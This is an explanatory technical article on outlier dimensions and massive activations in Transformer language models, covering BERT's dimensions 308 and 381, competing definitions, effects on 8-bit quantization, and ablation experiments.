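# Outlier dimensions in Transformer representations and their role in strong attention patterns

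## What are hidden states, and what is unusual about a few of their dimensions?

A Transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, represents a text as a sequence of vectors and updates them layer by layer. Each vector, called a hidden state, is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers representing one piece of the text at one layer. In most trained Transformers, a few positions in this list hold values far larger than the rest, and these positions are the same for most pieces of text and across many layers. Researchers call them outlier dimensions. The first detailed accounts, from 2021, describe them in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Extreme values have since been found in much larger models, where having a few huge numbers among many small ones makes the model harder to store in low precision.

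### From a word to a hidden state

BERT-base is the smaller of the two main models that Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018). Before it processes a text such as "birds sing", a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. BERT's preprocessing also adds special tokens, which don't correspond to any word. [CLS] opens every sequence, and its final vector serves as a summary of the whole input in classification tasks. [SEP] separates two texts that share an input and also marks the end. These special tokens occur in every input and in predictable places, and *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that they play an important role in BERT's attention. The example therefore has four tokens: [CLS], birds, sing, [SEP].

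The model now replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. For "sing", BERT adds three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its place in the sequence, and one for the sentence it belongs to. This vector and each later version of it are hidden states, meaning vectors that represent one token at one layer of the model. In BERT-base, a hidden state has 768 entries, each called a dimension or channel. Dimension 308 of "sing" at layer 2 and dimension 308 of "birds" at layer 9 are the same coordinate of two different hidden states, so we can check whether a particular dimension behaves oddly throughout the model. Larger models have longer hidden states. The smallest of Meta's models in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) has 4,096 dimensions, and the largest has 8,192.

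BERT-base has 12 layers, and each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. A block takes in hidden states and produces vectors of the same length. The model adds that output to what was there before, instead of overwriting it. Leaving normalization aside for the moment, block $i$ does this to the hidden state $h_i$ of a token:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)$$

The hidden state is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. A number that one block adds to dimension 308 stays there until a later block adds its negative.

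Elhage and colleagues also point out, leaving normalization aside, that such a stream has no privileged basis. If we rotate all the hidden states and rotate every matrix that acts on them to match, the model computes the same outputs, although each coordinate now holds a different number. Without normalization, then, the coordinates would be an arbitrary choice of axes, and we would have no reason to expect coordinate 308 to differ from coordinate 309. Normalization can make them differ because it treats coordinates one by one.

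### The two blocks

Attention is the only step at which information from one token enters the hidden state of another. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, 12 of them in BERT-base. In the formulation of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), whose *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the Transformer, each head multiplies the hidden state $x_i$ of token $i$ by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value:

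$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W^K, \qquad v_i = x_i W^V$$

In BERT-base each of these has 64 entries, since the 12 heads divide the 768 dimensions between them. The head then compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$. The score of such a pair is the attention logit, a dot product divided by the square root of the key length $d_k$. A softmax turns the logits into weights, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted average of the values:

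$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

In matrix form, for all tokens at once, this is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The block joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies them by one more matrix, which brings the result back to 768 entries.

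The softmax produces positive weights that sum to one, so a head cannot give zero weight to everything. The weights depend only on the differences between the logits in a row, so adding the same number to all of those logits leaves the weights unchanged.

The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant to keep the logits moderate. Vaswani and colleagues reason that if the entries of a query and a key were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_k$, so with 64 entries its typical size would be about 8. They suspected that logits much larger than the scaled ones would push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and learning stalls. The scaling works only as far as the assumption about means and variances holds.

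In BERT, every token can attend to every other token. GPT-2 and the LLaMA models predict the next token, so they apply a causal mask, which sets each token's attention logits for later tokens to minus infinity. As a result, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to.

The feed-forward block handles each token separately. In the original Transformer it consists of two matrix multiplications with a step in between that sets negative numbers to zero:

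$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The intermediate vector is longer than the hidden state, with 3,072 entries in BERT-base. The LLaMA models use a gated variant called SwiGLU, in which the block computes two projections of the same input, passes one through a smooth nonlinearity, and multiplies the two entry by entry. Because both factors depend on the input, the block's output can grow roughly with the square of a projection instead of linearly.

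### When attention is sharp

For each token, a head produces one row of weights. Entropy measures how widely the row spreads:

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log_2 a_{ij}$$

Here are two possible rows for the token "sing".

| Row of weights | [CLS] | birds | sing | [SEP] | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| Concentrated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.24 bits |

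In the uniform row, each token contributes $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ bits, and the total of 2 bits is the maximum for four tokens. In the concentrated row, [SEP] contributes about 0.04 bits and the other three tokens together about 0.20. Attention is sharp when the entropy is low, with the weights concentrated on few tokens. The maximum entropy is $\log_2 n$ for $n$ tokens, or 9 bits for a text of 512 tokens, so entropies from texts of different lengths are not directly comparable.

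To get from the first row to the second, the logit of [SEP] only has to exceed the other three by $\ln 97$, or about 4.6, because the softmax exponentiates the logits.

Entropy does not measure where the weight goes. A head in which every token attends only to the token just before it is perfectly sharp, and its weights, drawn as a square map with one row per token, form a diagonal line. If most tokens attend to the same token instead, the map shows a vertical stripe, called a vertical attention pattern. The stripe often falls on a token that carries little meaning, such as [SEP] or the first token of a text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) uses the established term "attention sink" for a token that draws a disproportionate share of attention regardless of its semantic relevance.

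### Normalization, before or after the block

Because every block adds to the residual stream, nothing in the bare sum keeps its size under control. Transformers therefore rescale hidden states at regular points. The older method is LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced in *Layer Normalization* (2016). For a hidden state $h$ with $d$ dimensions it takes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ over the token's own coordinates, standardizes each coordinate, and then applies a learned gain $\gamma_j$ and a learned bias $\beta_j$:

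$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} h_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}(h_j-\mu)^2}, \qquad \text{LayerNorm}(h)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{h_j-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_j$$

LayerNorm computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each token, but it applies the same gains and biases to every token. Each LayerNorm in BERT-base has 768 gains and 768 biases, one pair per dimension.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that the rescaling accounts for the success of LayerNorm and that subtracting the mean is dispensable. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square and keeps only the gain:

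$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{l} h_l^2}}$$

Before the gain is applied, the output of RMSNorm always has length $\sqrt{d}$, about 27.7 for 768 dimensions and 64 for 4,096, so one coordinate can take a larger share only if the others shrink. For example, RMSNorm leaves the four-dimensional vector $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ as it is. If the last entry is changed to 9, the result is $(0.22, -0.22, 0.22, 1.96)$. The first three entries shrink to about a fifth of their size, although they did not change in the input. LayerNorm, with gains of 1 and biases of 0, gives $(-0.39, -0.91, -0.39, 1.69)$ for the same vector. The large entry also raises the mean, so the other entries come out negative.

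Designers can put this step in either of two places, and Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, set the two arrangements side by side. Written for a single block, they are:

$$\text{post-norm:}\quad h_{i+1} = \text{Norm}\big(h_i + F_i(h_i)\big)$$

$$\text{pre-norm:}\quad h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i\big(\text{Norm}(h_i)\big)$$

The original Transformer and BERT are post-norm. GPT-2 and the LLaMA models are pre-norm, GPT-2 with LayerNorm and LLaMA with RMSNorm. (Xiong and colleagues mistakenly group GPT-2 with the post-norm models in their introduction.) Later models switched to pre-norm because it makes training easier. Xiong and colleagues showed that a post-norm model has large gradients near its output layer at the start of training, so it needs a warm-up period with very small learning rates, while a pre-norm model has well-behaved gradients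 from the beginning. According to Sun and colleagues, most major language models now use pre-norm.

The placement of LayerNorm affects the values one measures in hidden states. In a post-norm model, every hidden state is the output of a LayerNorm, so its values reflect that LayerNorm's gains and biases. A pre-norm model normalizes only the copy of the hidden state that enters each block. The sum itself is not normalized until just before the prediction, so its coordinates can grow very large.

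The placement of normalization also matters for the argument about rotations. In BERT, gains and biases act on individual coordinates of the stream itself, so the architecture has preferred axes. In a pre-norm model with RMSNorm, one can absorb the gain into the matrix that follows, as Sun and colleagues do. The remaining normalization depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves, so the model's forward computation has no preferred coordinates. Extreme values still settle in particular coordinates in these models, so the formulas alone cannot explain them.

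### Dimensions 308 and 381

BERT-base is the standard example. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) ran a randomly chosen passage of Wikipedia text through the model and plotted the hidden states at every layer. Two of the 768 dimensions stood out, dimension 308 with high-magnitude values in most layers and dimension 381 in layers 7 to 10. (Counting starts at zero, so dimension 308 is the 309th entry.) They had already singled out the same two dimensions because their LayerNorm parameters are far from the average in layer after layer.

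Those parameters can make a dimension extreme in more than one way. In layer 9, the gains of the output LayerNorm average 0.83. Dimension 308 has the largest gain of all 768 dimensions, 1.62, and dimension 381 has the smallest, 0.26. In layer 1, dimension 308 has a low gain, 0.34 against an average of 0.76, but its bias of −1.33 is the largest in magnitude, against an average of −0.04. In layer 11, dimension 381 has a gain of only 0.19 and a bias of 1.23, again the largest in the layer. The difference matters because a large gain magnifies whatever value a token already has in that dimension, so the result still varies with the text, while a large bias adds the same amount to every token.

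Trained Transformers have two other peculiarities, which researchers noticed largely without reference to single dimensions. Their hidden states tend to point in similar directions, even for unrelated words, which is called anisotropy. Many of their attention heads also put most of their weight on a few tokens, often special tokens or the first token. Both peculiarities depend on dot products. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. An attention logit is the dot product of a query and a key, each of which the head computes from a hidden state. Because a dot product is a sum, one very large term can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Two dimensions out of 768 could therefore, in principle, cause both peculiarities. Finding out whether they do in trained models requires measurement and intervention,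 and the answer may differ between the two.

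## How are outlier dimensions defined and measured?

Researchers have no common rule for which dimensions count as outliers. Some look for unusual LayerNorm parameters, and others look at the values in the hidden states. One group also requires that removing the dimension harms the model. These rules can select different dimensions in the same model, so a claim about outliers is hard to judge without knowing which rule the researchers used.

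### Rules that look at parameters

Kovaleva and colleagues identify outlier dimensions from the gains and biases of the LayerNorm at the end of each layer. A dimension is an outlier if, in at least half of the layers, its gain and bias both lie at least three standard deviations from that layer's mean gain and mean bias, respectively.

In each layer of BERT-base, 4 to 24 LayerNorm gains and 2 to 9 biases lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, but few dimensions have both an outlying gain and an outlying bias in many layers. In the parameter values that Kovaleva and colleagues report, dimension 308 meets both conditions in 8 of the 12 layers and dimension 381 in 7. The gain of dimension 381 is below average in all 12 layers and that of dimension 308 in 8, so the conditions do not select only the dimensions that LayerNorm amplifies.

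Kovaleva and colleagues adjusted the thresholds for some models. For BERT-large, which has 24 layers, they lowered the required share of layers from a half to a third. For RoBERTa, a later model with BERT's architecture, the gains had a somewhat different distribution, and they lowered the distance threshold to two standard deviations.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, call this definition "not entirely formal". Some dimensions with extreme parameters turn out to matter little, so Puccetti and colleagues also require at least five times more damage to accuracy when the dimension is disabled. They measure the damage on MNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This requirement makes the definition partly circular, because outlier dimensions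 are then important partly by definition. The test also has to suit the model, so they had to replace MNLI with an image task for a Vision Transformer, which classifies images.

A rule based on parameters also fails when the parameters are not unusual. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained small models with several kinds of normalization, including a version of RMSNorm without learned gains. Outliers appeared in all of them and were most extreme in the model without gains. Finding outliers in such a model requires looking at the hidden states.

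### Rules that look at hidden states

The simplest method is to find the dimension where each vector has its largest or smallest entry. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) ran 10,000 movie-review sentences and 10,000 questions from the website Quora through BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, producing more than 3.5 million vectors per model. In BERT, dimension 557 held the minimum of 96.60% of the vectors. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 held the maximum of every vector, and dimension 77 held the minimum of 88.19%. If the position of the minimum were random, each dimension would hold it in about 0.13% of cases. The method needs no threshold, but it ignores size, so it counts a vector's smallest entry even when that entry is barely smaller than the next.

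Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) encountered outliers in *LLM.int8()* while trying to save memory by doing a model's matrix multiplications with 8-bit integers, which range from −127 to 127. The usual method divides a set of numbers by the largest magnitude among them, multiplies by 127 and rounds. If the largest magnitude is 3.5, neighboring integers represent numbers 0.028 apart, and a value of 0.2 becomes 7. If the set also contains an outlier of 60, neighboring integers represent numbers 0.47 apart, and 0.2 rounds to zero. Scaling each token separately does not help, because an outlier dimension is large for nearly every token. In a model with 13 billion parameters, 8-bit arithmetic with per-token scaling raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.45 to 16.48. When Dettmers and colleagues multiplied the few outlier dimensions in 16-bit precision and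 left the other 99.9% of the values in 8 bits, perplexity returned to 12.45.

Their definition reflects this purpose. An outlier dimension must reach a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. They chose 6.0 because separately handling all dimensions with values that large stopped the loss of accuracy. They set the two percentages so that the rule would find a single outlier in their smallest model. These thresholds are sensible for 8-bit arithmetic, but there is no theoretical reason they should be right for other models.

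*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines outliers as single values instead of whole dimensions. A value is a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude across all tokens and dimensions at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest reported value is 2,622, against a median of 0.2. A short sentence produces about 40,000 values per layer in this model, and at most four of them are massive activations.

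The thresholds of 6.0 and 100 are on different scales. Sun, Chen and colleagues apply the threshold of 100 to the residual stream, which can grow in a pre-norm model. Dettmers and colleagues apply the threshold of 6.0 to the inputs to matrix multiplications, most of which have just been normalized in such a model. After RMSNorm with a gain of 1, no entry of a 4,096-dimensional vector can exceed 64, however large it was before.

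He and colleagues wanted a measure that does not depend on such scales. They first compute the root mean square $s_j$ of each dimension $j$ over $n$ tokens, where $x_{tj}$ is the value for token $t$, and then the kurtosis of these numbers over the $d$ dimensions:

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} x_{tj}^2}, \qquad \text{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

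The kurtosis is 1 when all dimensions are equally large, and approaches $d$, the number of dimensions (768 in BERT-base), when one is much larger than the rest. Multiplying all hidden states by the same factor does not change it. A second measure is the ratio of the largest to the median magnitude in each token's vector, usually averaged over tokens. Neither measure shows which dimensions are outliers or sets a cutoff. Both are useful mainly for comparing layers, models or stages of training.

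### The rules on a small example

Take a model with only six dimensions and a text that begins "The small birds sing". The hidden states at one layer might look like this:

| Token | Dim. 0 | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Dim. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 7 | −0.4 | 800 | −2 | 0.3 |
| small | 0.5 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −3 | −0.2 |
| birds | −0.3 | 9 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −2 | 0.4 |
| sing | 0.4 | 8 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −3 | 0.4 |

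Suppose the text has 2,050 tokens, the remaining tokens repeat the last three rows, and all layers look alike. We need the longer text because one token in a four-token text is 25% of the positions, so the 6% threshold of Dettmers and colleagues could not exclude anything.

| Rule | What it picks out |
|---|---|
| Position of the extreme value (Luo and colleagues) | Dimension 4, the minimum of every vector, and dimension 1, the maximum of every vector but one |
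| At least 6.0 in enough layers and positions (Dettmers and colleagues) | Dimension 1 |
| Above 100 and about 1,000 times the median (Sun, Chen and colleagues) | The single value 800 in dimension 3 |
| Kurtosis (He and colleagues) | No particular dimension; a score of 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 6 |

The threshold rule does not select dimension 4 because its magnitude never reaches 6.0, even though it always has the minimum value. Dimension 3 reaches 800, but only at one position in 2,050 (0.05%). The median magnitude in the table is 0.4, so 800 is 2,000 times the median. The values in dimension 1 are about 20 times the median and far below 100.

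For the kurtosis, the mean squares $s_j^2$ are about 312 for dimension 3, 70 for dimension 1, 7 for dimension 4 and 0.4 for the other three together. This gives

$$\text{Kurt} \approx \frac{6\,(312^2 + 70^2 + 7^2)}{(312 + 70 + 7 + 0.4)^2} \approx 4.0$$

Leaving out the first token removes the value of 800, but the kurtosis rises to 4.9 because no other dimension now has values as large as those in dimension 1. A high kurtosis can therefore come from large values at one token or at all of them. The ratio of largest to median magnitude distinguishes these cases better if we compute it for each token. It is 667 for "The" and between 18 and 20 for the others, but averaging over the whole text nearly hides the difference.

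### Large for most tokens, or huge for a few

From here on, "outlier dimension" means a dimension whose values are extreme across many layers and for most tokens, like dimension 1 in the example. The 800 in dimension 3 is a massive activation. Sun, Chen and colleagues make the same distinction, defining a massive activation as a single value at a particular token and dimension, whereas an outlier dimension covers the values at all tokens.

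Sun, Chen and colleagues also checked whether massive activations occur in outlier dimensions. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur in dimensions 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token. The researchers then applied the thresholds of Dettmers and colleagues to both models, counting only dimensions that met them on more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

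That separation does not hold in every model. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that dimensions 1423 and 1806 of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba, exceed 1,000 at the first token. But dimension 1423 is also consistently large for most other tokens. Because the same dimension can show both patterns, it is safer to treat the distinction as one between patterns of values than between dimensions.

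Qiu and colleagues call a fixed dimension that is large for most tokens a "residual sink", which corresponds to an outlier dimension here. The name comes from plots of the hidden states with one row per token and one column per dimension, where such a dimension appears as a vertical stripe, just as an attention sink does in an attention map. In an attention map, however, each column stands for a token rather than a dimension. They group massive activations with attention sinks because the tokens that carry these activations are often the ones that attract attention.

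### Why the numbers differ between copies of a model

Kovaleva and colleagues identify dimensions 308 and 381 as outliers in BERT-base, while Luo and colleagues identify 557. The two groups more likely used separately trained versions of BERT-base than got different results because of their methods, since both methods identify the same pair, 77 and 588, in RoBERTa-base. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that even the copies of BERT-base distributed by Google and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face have outliers at different positions and with different signs, despite having the same configuration.

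The index of an outlier dimension is arbitrary because we can renumber BERT's coordinates without changing its outputs, as long as we reorder the matrices, gains and biases to match. The gains and biases rule out most of the rotations described earlier, but they still allow this renumbering. Before training, coordinate 308 differs from its neighbors only by chance, and random differences between training runs determine which coordinates become extreme.

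Retraining a model can change which dimensions are outliers. When Luo and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-base model from scratch, the largest value in 82.56% of its vectors was in dimension 81 instead of 588, and they attribute the change to the different initialization. Puccetti and colleagues examined one of several BERT-base models that Google researchers had trained from different random initializations. Its outliers were dimensions 218 and 674 at every saved checkpoint of that training run. An index therefore identifies an outlier only within one trained model, and researchers have to search again in each newly trained copy.

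### Model size and training choices

Dettmers and colleagues applied their rule to ten language models with 117 million to 13 billion parameters. Six of them show the trend:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Positions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% |
| Meta | 1.3 billion | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| Meta | 2.7 billion | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% |
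| GPT-J | 6.0 billion | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| Meta | 6.7 billion | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| Meta | 13 billion | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

As models grow from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the outliers spread from part of the model to all layers and about three quarters of the positions. Ordinary 8-bit methods begin to fail at about the same size. In the 6.7-billion model, a 2,048-token text produces about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six dimensions. Six or seven dimensions are only about 0.1% of the total in models of this size. Their values are 3 to 20 times larger than the largest values in other dimensions, which usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5. Most outlier dimensions are always positive or always negative.

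The jump looks less sudden given that the models on either side of it come from different research groups, which used different training software. GPT-J comes from EleutherAI and the 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta. Meta's nearest smaller model has 2.7 billion parameters, so the change in Meta's models could have come anywhere between those two sizes. The share of affected positions even falls between 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Dettmers and colleagues found a smoother relationship when they ordered the models by perplexity instead of size. In that ordering, the number of outlier dimensions never falls as the models get better at predicting text. They concluded that size is only one factor, alongside others such as the amount and quality of the training data.

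Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested the role of training directly by training 6-billion-parameter models with the same architecture under different settings. They then converted the weights and activations to 8-bit integers and measured the drop in average score across eight tasks. The score fell by 0.09% with strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, and by 1.36% with weight decay a hundred times weaker. Training in the 16-bit format fp16 with fairly weak weight decay led to a 1.73% drop, while the same setting in bf16, a 16-bit format that covers a wider range of magnitudes, led to no drop.

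They then trained a model with 52 billion parameters under the best settings. Its average score was 77.31 before the conversion and 77.39 after it. Meta's OPT-66B, the closest OPT model in size, lost about 42% in the tests by Dettmers and colleagues. A model can therefore have far more than 6.7 billion parameters without performing much worse in 8-bit arithmetic. According to He and colleagues, a redesigned block combined with a different optimizer also greatly reduced outliers in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

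The implications of the Cohere experiments for outlier dimensions are less clear because they depend on the definition. With the threshold of 6.0, Ahmadian and colleagues found no outlier dimensions in any of their 6-billion-parameter models, including those that the 8-bit conversion had damaged. They then lowered the threshold to 4.2, where their smallest model had exactly one. At this threshold, the 6-billion variant most damaged by the conversion had six outlier dimensions, and nearly all the others still had none. When they instead counted values more than four standard deviations above a token's mean, the final 6-billion model had 7 outlier dimensions and the 410-million model had 55, although both tolerated the conversion well. They saw no clear link between these counts and how much the conversion damaged a model. So their training choices kept the values small in absolute terms, but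 some dimensions still had much larger values than the rest.

### Newer models

For massive activations, the broadest survey is that of Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. They turned the loose definition of Sun, Chen and colleagues into a strict formula. Writing $|h|$ for all the magnitudes at a layer, it requires

$$\max |h| > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad \max |h| \ge 1000 \cdot \text{median}\,|h|$$

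They applied it to 18 models, including GPT-2, several LLaMA models and three generations of Google's Gemma. When the text started with a beginning-of-sequence token, as most of these models expect, every model except OLMo-2-7B had massive activations, and the values in the Gemma-3 models exceeded the fp16 format's maximum of about 65,500. Without the token, Gemma-7B and the two Gemma-2 models had no massive activations, and the Gemma-3 values were much smaller.

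Only some of the patterns that Sun, Chen and colleagues had described appear in all the models. Massive activations are always few and confined to very few dimensions. They stay constant through the middle layers in LLaMA2-7B, but keep growing from layer to layer in Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma-3 models. Sun, Chen and colleagues had found them on opening tokens, punctuation and words with little meaning, but in Falcon-7B and two of the Gemma-3 models they also occur on words such as "polished" and "cold".

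The formula can be misleading when used to compare models. Owen and colleagues trained two versions of a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, one with a method that keeps the weights from growing unevenly. The method cut the largest activation from 1,416 to 235, but that version still had massive activations by the formula because the median also fell, from 0.8 to 0.2.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, still describe massive activations as pervasive in large language models, but some recent designs do without them. Qiu and colleagues compared four open models, recording attention maps and hidden states on the same texts:

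| Model | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Weak | No | Yes |
| GPT-OSS | Not on tokens of the text | No | Yes |

Qwen3-Next has an extra gate in its attention blocks, which lets the model scale down a block's output directly. The largest value in its residual stream is only 38.5, but dimension 1572 is still consistently larger than all others across tokens. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, gives each softmax a learned extra term that can absorb attention, so no token of the text has to. Both models lack massive activations but still have outlier dimensions. The comparison covers only four models, which differ in many other ways, so it shows only a correlation between these attention changes and the missing massive activations. Still, it shows that a model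 can have dimensions that are large for most tokens without having huge values at a few.

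## What happens when outlier dimensions are removed?

A dimension can hold large values without affecting what a model predicts. Researchers test whether a model depends on a dimension by ablation, which means removing part of the model or fixing its value and measuring what changes. In BERT, removing two of the 768 dimensions ruins many of the predictions. This result is harder to interpret than it looks because the researchers set the dimensions to zero, which is far from their normal values.

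### Two dimensions in BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues set the gain and bias of one dimension to zero in the LayerNorm at the end of every BERT layer, which made that dimension zero for every token in each layer's output. In BERT-base, this changes 24 of about 110 million parameters.

The first experiment measured how removing outlier dimensions affects BERT's performance on its training task, predicting hidden tokens. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The control experiment removed the same number of randomly chosen non-outlier dimensions and averaged the results over 1,000 draws.

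| Model | Outliers | Intact | Random dimensions removed | Worst outlier removed | All outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 3.21 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 5.23 | 7.85 |

A loss of 2.30 means the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of 10%, and a loss of 4.53 means about 1%. In one example, RoBERTa filled six gaps in a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*. The intact model predicted four of the original words and plausible substitutes for the other two. With its two outlier dimensions removed, its output described the film as a blend of comedy, "dinner" and horror.

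In BERT-base, removing dimension 308 alone raises the loss by 1.03 and removing dimension 381 alone raises it by 0.14, but removing both raises it by 2.23. This is about twice the sum of the two separate increases, which suggests that each dimension can partly make up for the loss of the other.

The damage also builds up over layers. Removing both dimensions only in the last layer had little effect, while removing them in the last two layers raised the loss to 2.67. Large parameters matter more when they are at the same position across layers than when they are scattered over the model. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the 24 LayerNorm positions with the largest biases, wherever they were, the loss rose to 3.42, compared with 4.53 when the two outlier dimensions were removed.

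For models outside the BERT family, every dimension was disabled in turn, and the most damaging ones were then removed together. Removing two dimensions raised XLNet's loss from 5.2 to 8.4 and ELECTRA's from 4.8 to 8.1. Because these dimensions were chosen for the damage they cause and not for their size, the result shows that a few dimensions matter far more than the rest, but not that the largest ones do.

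GPT-2 seemed much more robust. Disabling one dimension in its 770-million-parameter version raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, which Kovaleva and colleagues attribute to the model's size. But the intervention was also weaker. Because GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, they zeroed the weights through which the feed-forward blocks write to the dimension. The embedding and the attention blocks could still write to it. However, disabling six dimensions together raised GPT-2's perplexity more than 300-fold.

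### Damage to tasks

Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, by continuing its training on examples of each task. They then removed dimensions 308 and 381. The score on MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, fell by 27.9 points from 84.1, while removing random pairs of other dimensions changed it by 0.3 points.

The two dimensions matter for different tasks. Removing 308 lowered the score on STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are) by 23.4 points, but the score on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable) by only 2.2. Removing 381 lowered the STS-B score by 4.4 points and the CoLA score by 22.2.

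These numbers come from one fine-tuning run per task. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five runs:

| BERT-base after fine-tuning | MNLI | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 84.5 ± 0.2 | 56.9 ± 1.5 | 89.0 ± 0.3 |
| Two random dimensions removed | 84.5 ± 0.2 | 56.4 ± 1.5 | 88.9 ± 0.3 |
| 308 removed | 81.4 ± 1.1 | 47.3 ± 1.2 | 56.9 ± 17.4 |
| 381 removed | 73.2 ± 2.1 | 33.8 ± 9.4 | 78.1 ± 4.8 |
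| Both removed | 58.4 ± 3.3 | 15.9 ± 4.2 | 35.7 ± 15.3 |

In every column, removing outlier dimensions hurts performance, and the amount of damage differs between the two dimensions. The exact size of the effect on a task like STS-B is unreliable because it varies so much between runs.

Puccetti and colleagues also removed the dimensions one layer at a time. Removing dimension 381 had the largest effect in layers 4 to 6, while removing dimension 308 affected the prediction of masked tokens most in the final layers.

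Almost all of the damage disappears if the dimensions are removed before fine-tuning. Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing both dimensions at that stage lowered scores by 0.7 to 2.9 points, depending on the task, and by 1.4 on MNLI. So fine-tuning can repair the model, but this is a weak test of what the dimensions contribute because, as Kovaleva and colleagues note, even a BERT with random weights can learn these tasks fairly well through fine-tuning.

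Removing outlier dimensions can also harm an image model. Puccetti and colleagues removed two candidate outliers, dimensions 187 and 759, from a Vision Transformer, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, fell from 92.5% to 84.9%. Removing two random dimensions lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, removing the outliers made almost no difference (98.6% against 98.5%). The researchers suggest that ten classes may lie far enough apart in the model's representations for it to distinguish them without the outliers. They found no outliers in a protein sequence model or a speech model.

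### Zero or the average

Suppose that a dimension $j$ has the average value $\mu_j$ over many tokens. Its value for token $t$ is then

$$x_{tj} = \mu_j + \delta_{tj}$$

where $\delta_{tj}$ is the part that varies with the text. Setting the dimension to zero removes both parts. Setting it to $\mu_j$, called mean ablation, removes only the variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output of attention heads in the same way. For an ordinary dimension, whose average is close to zero, the two ablations are nearly the same. For an outlier dimension they can be very different.

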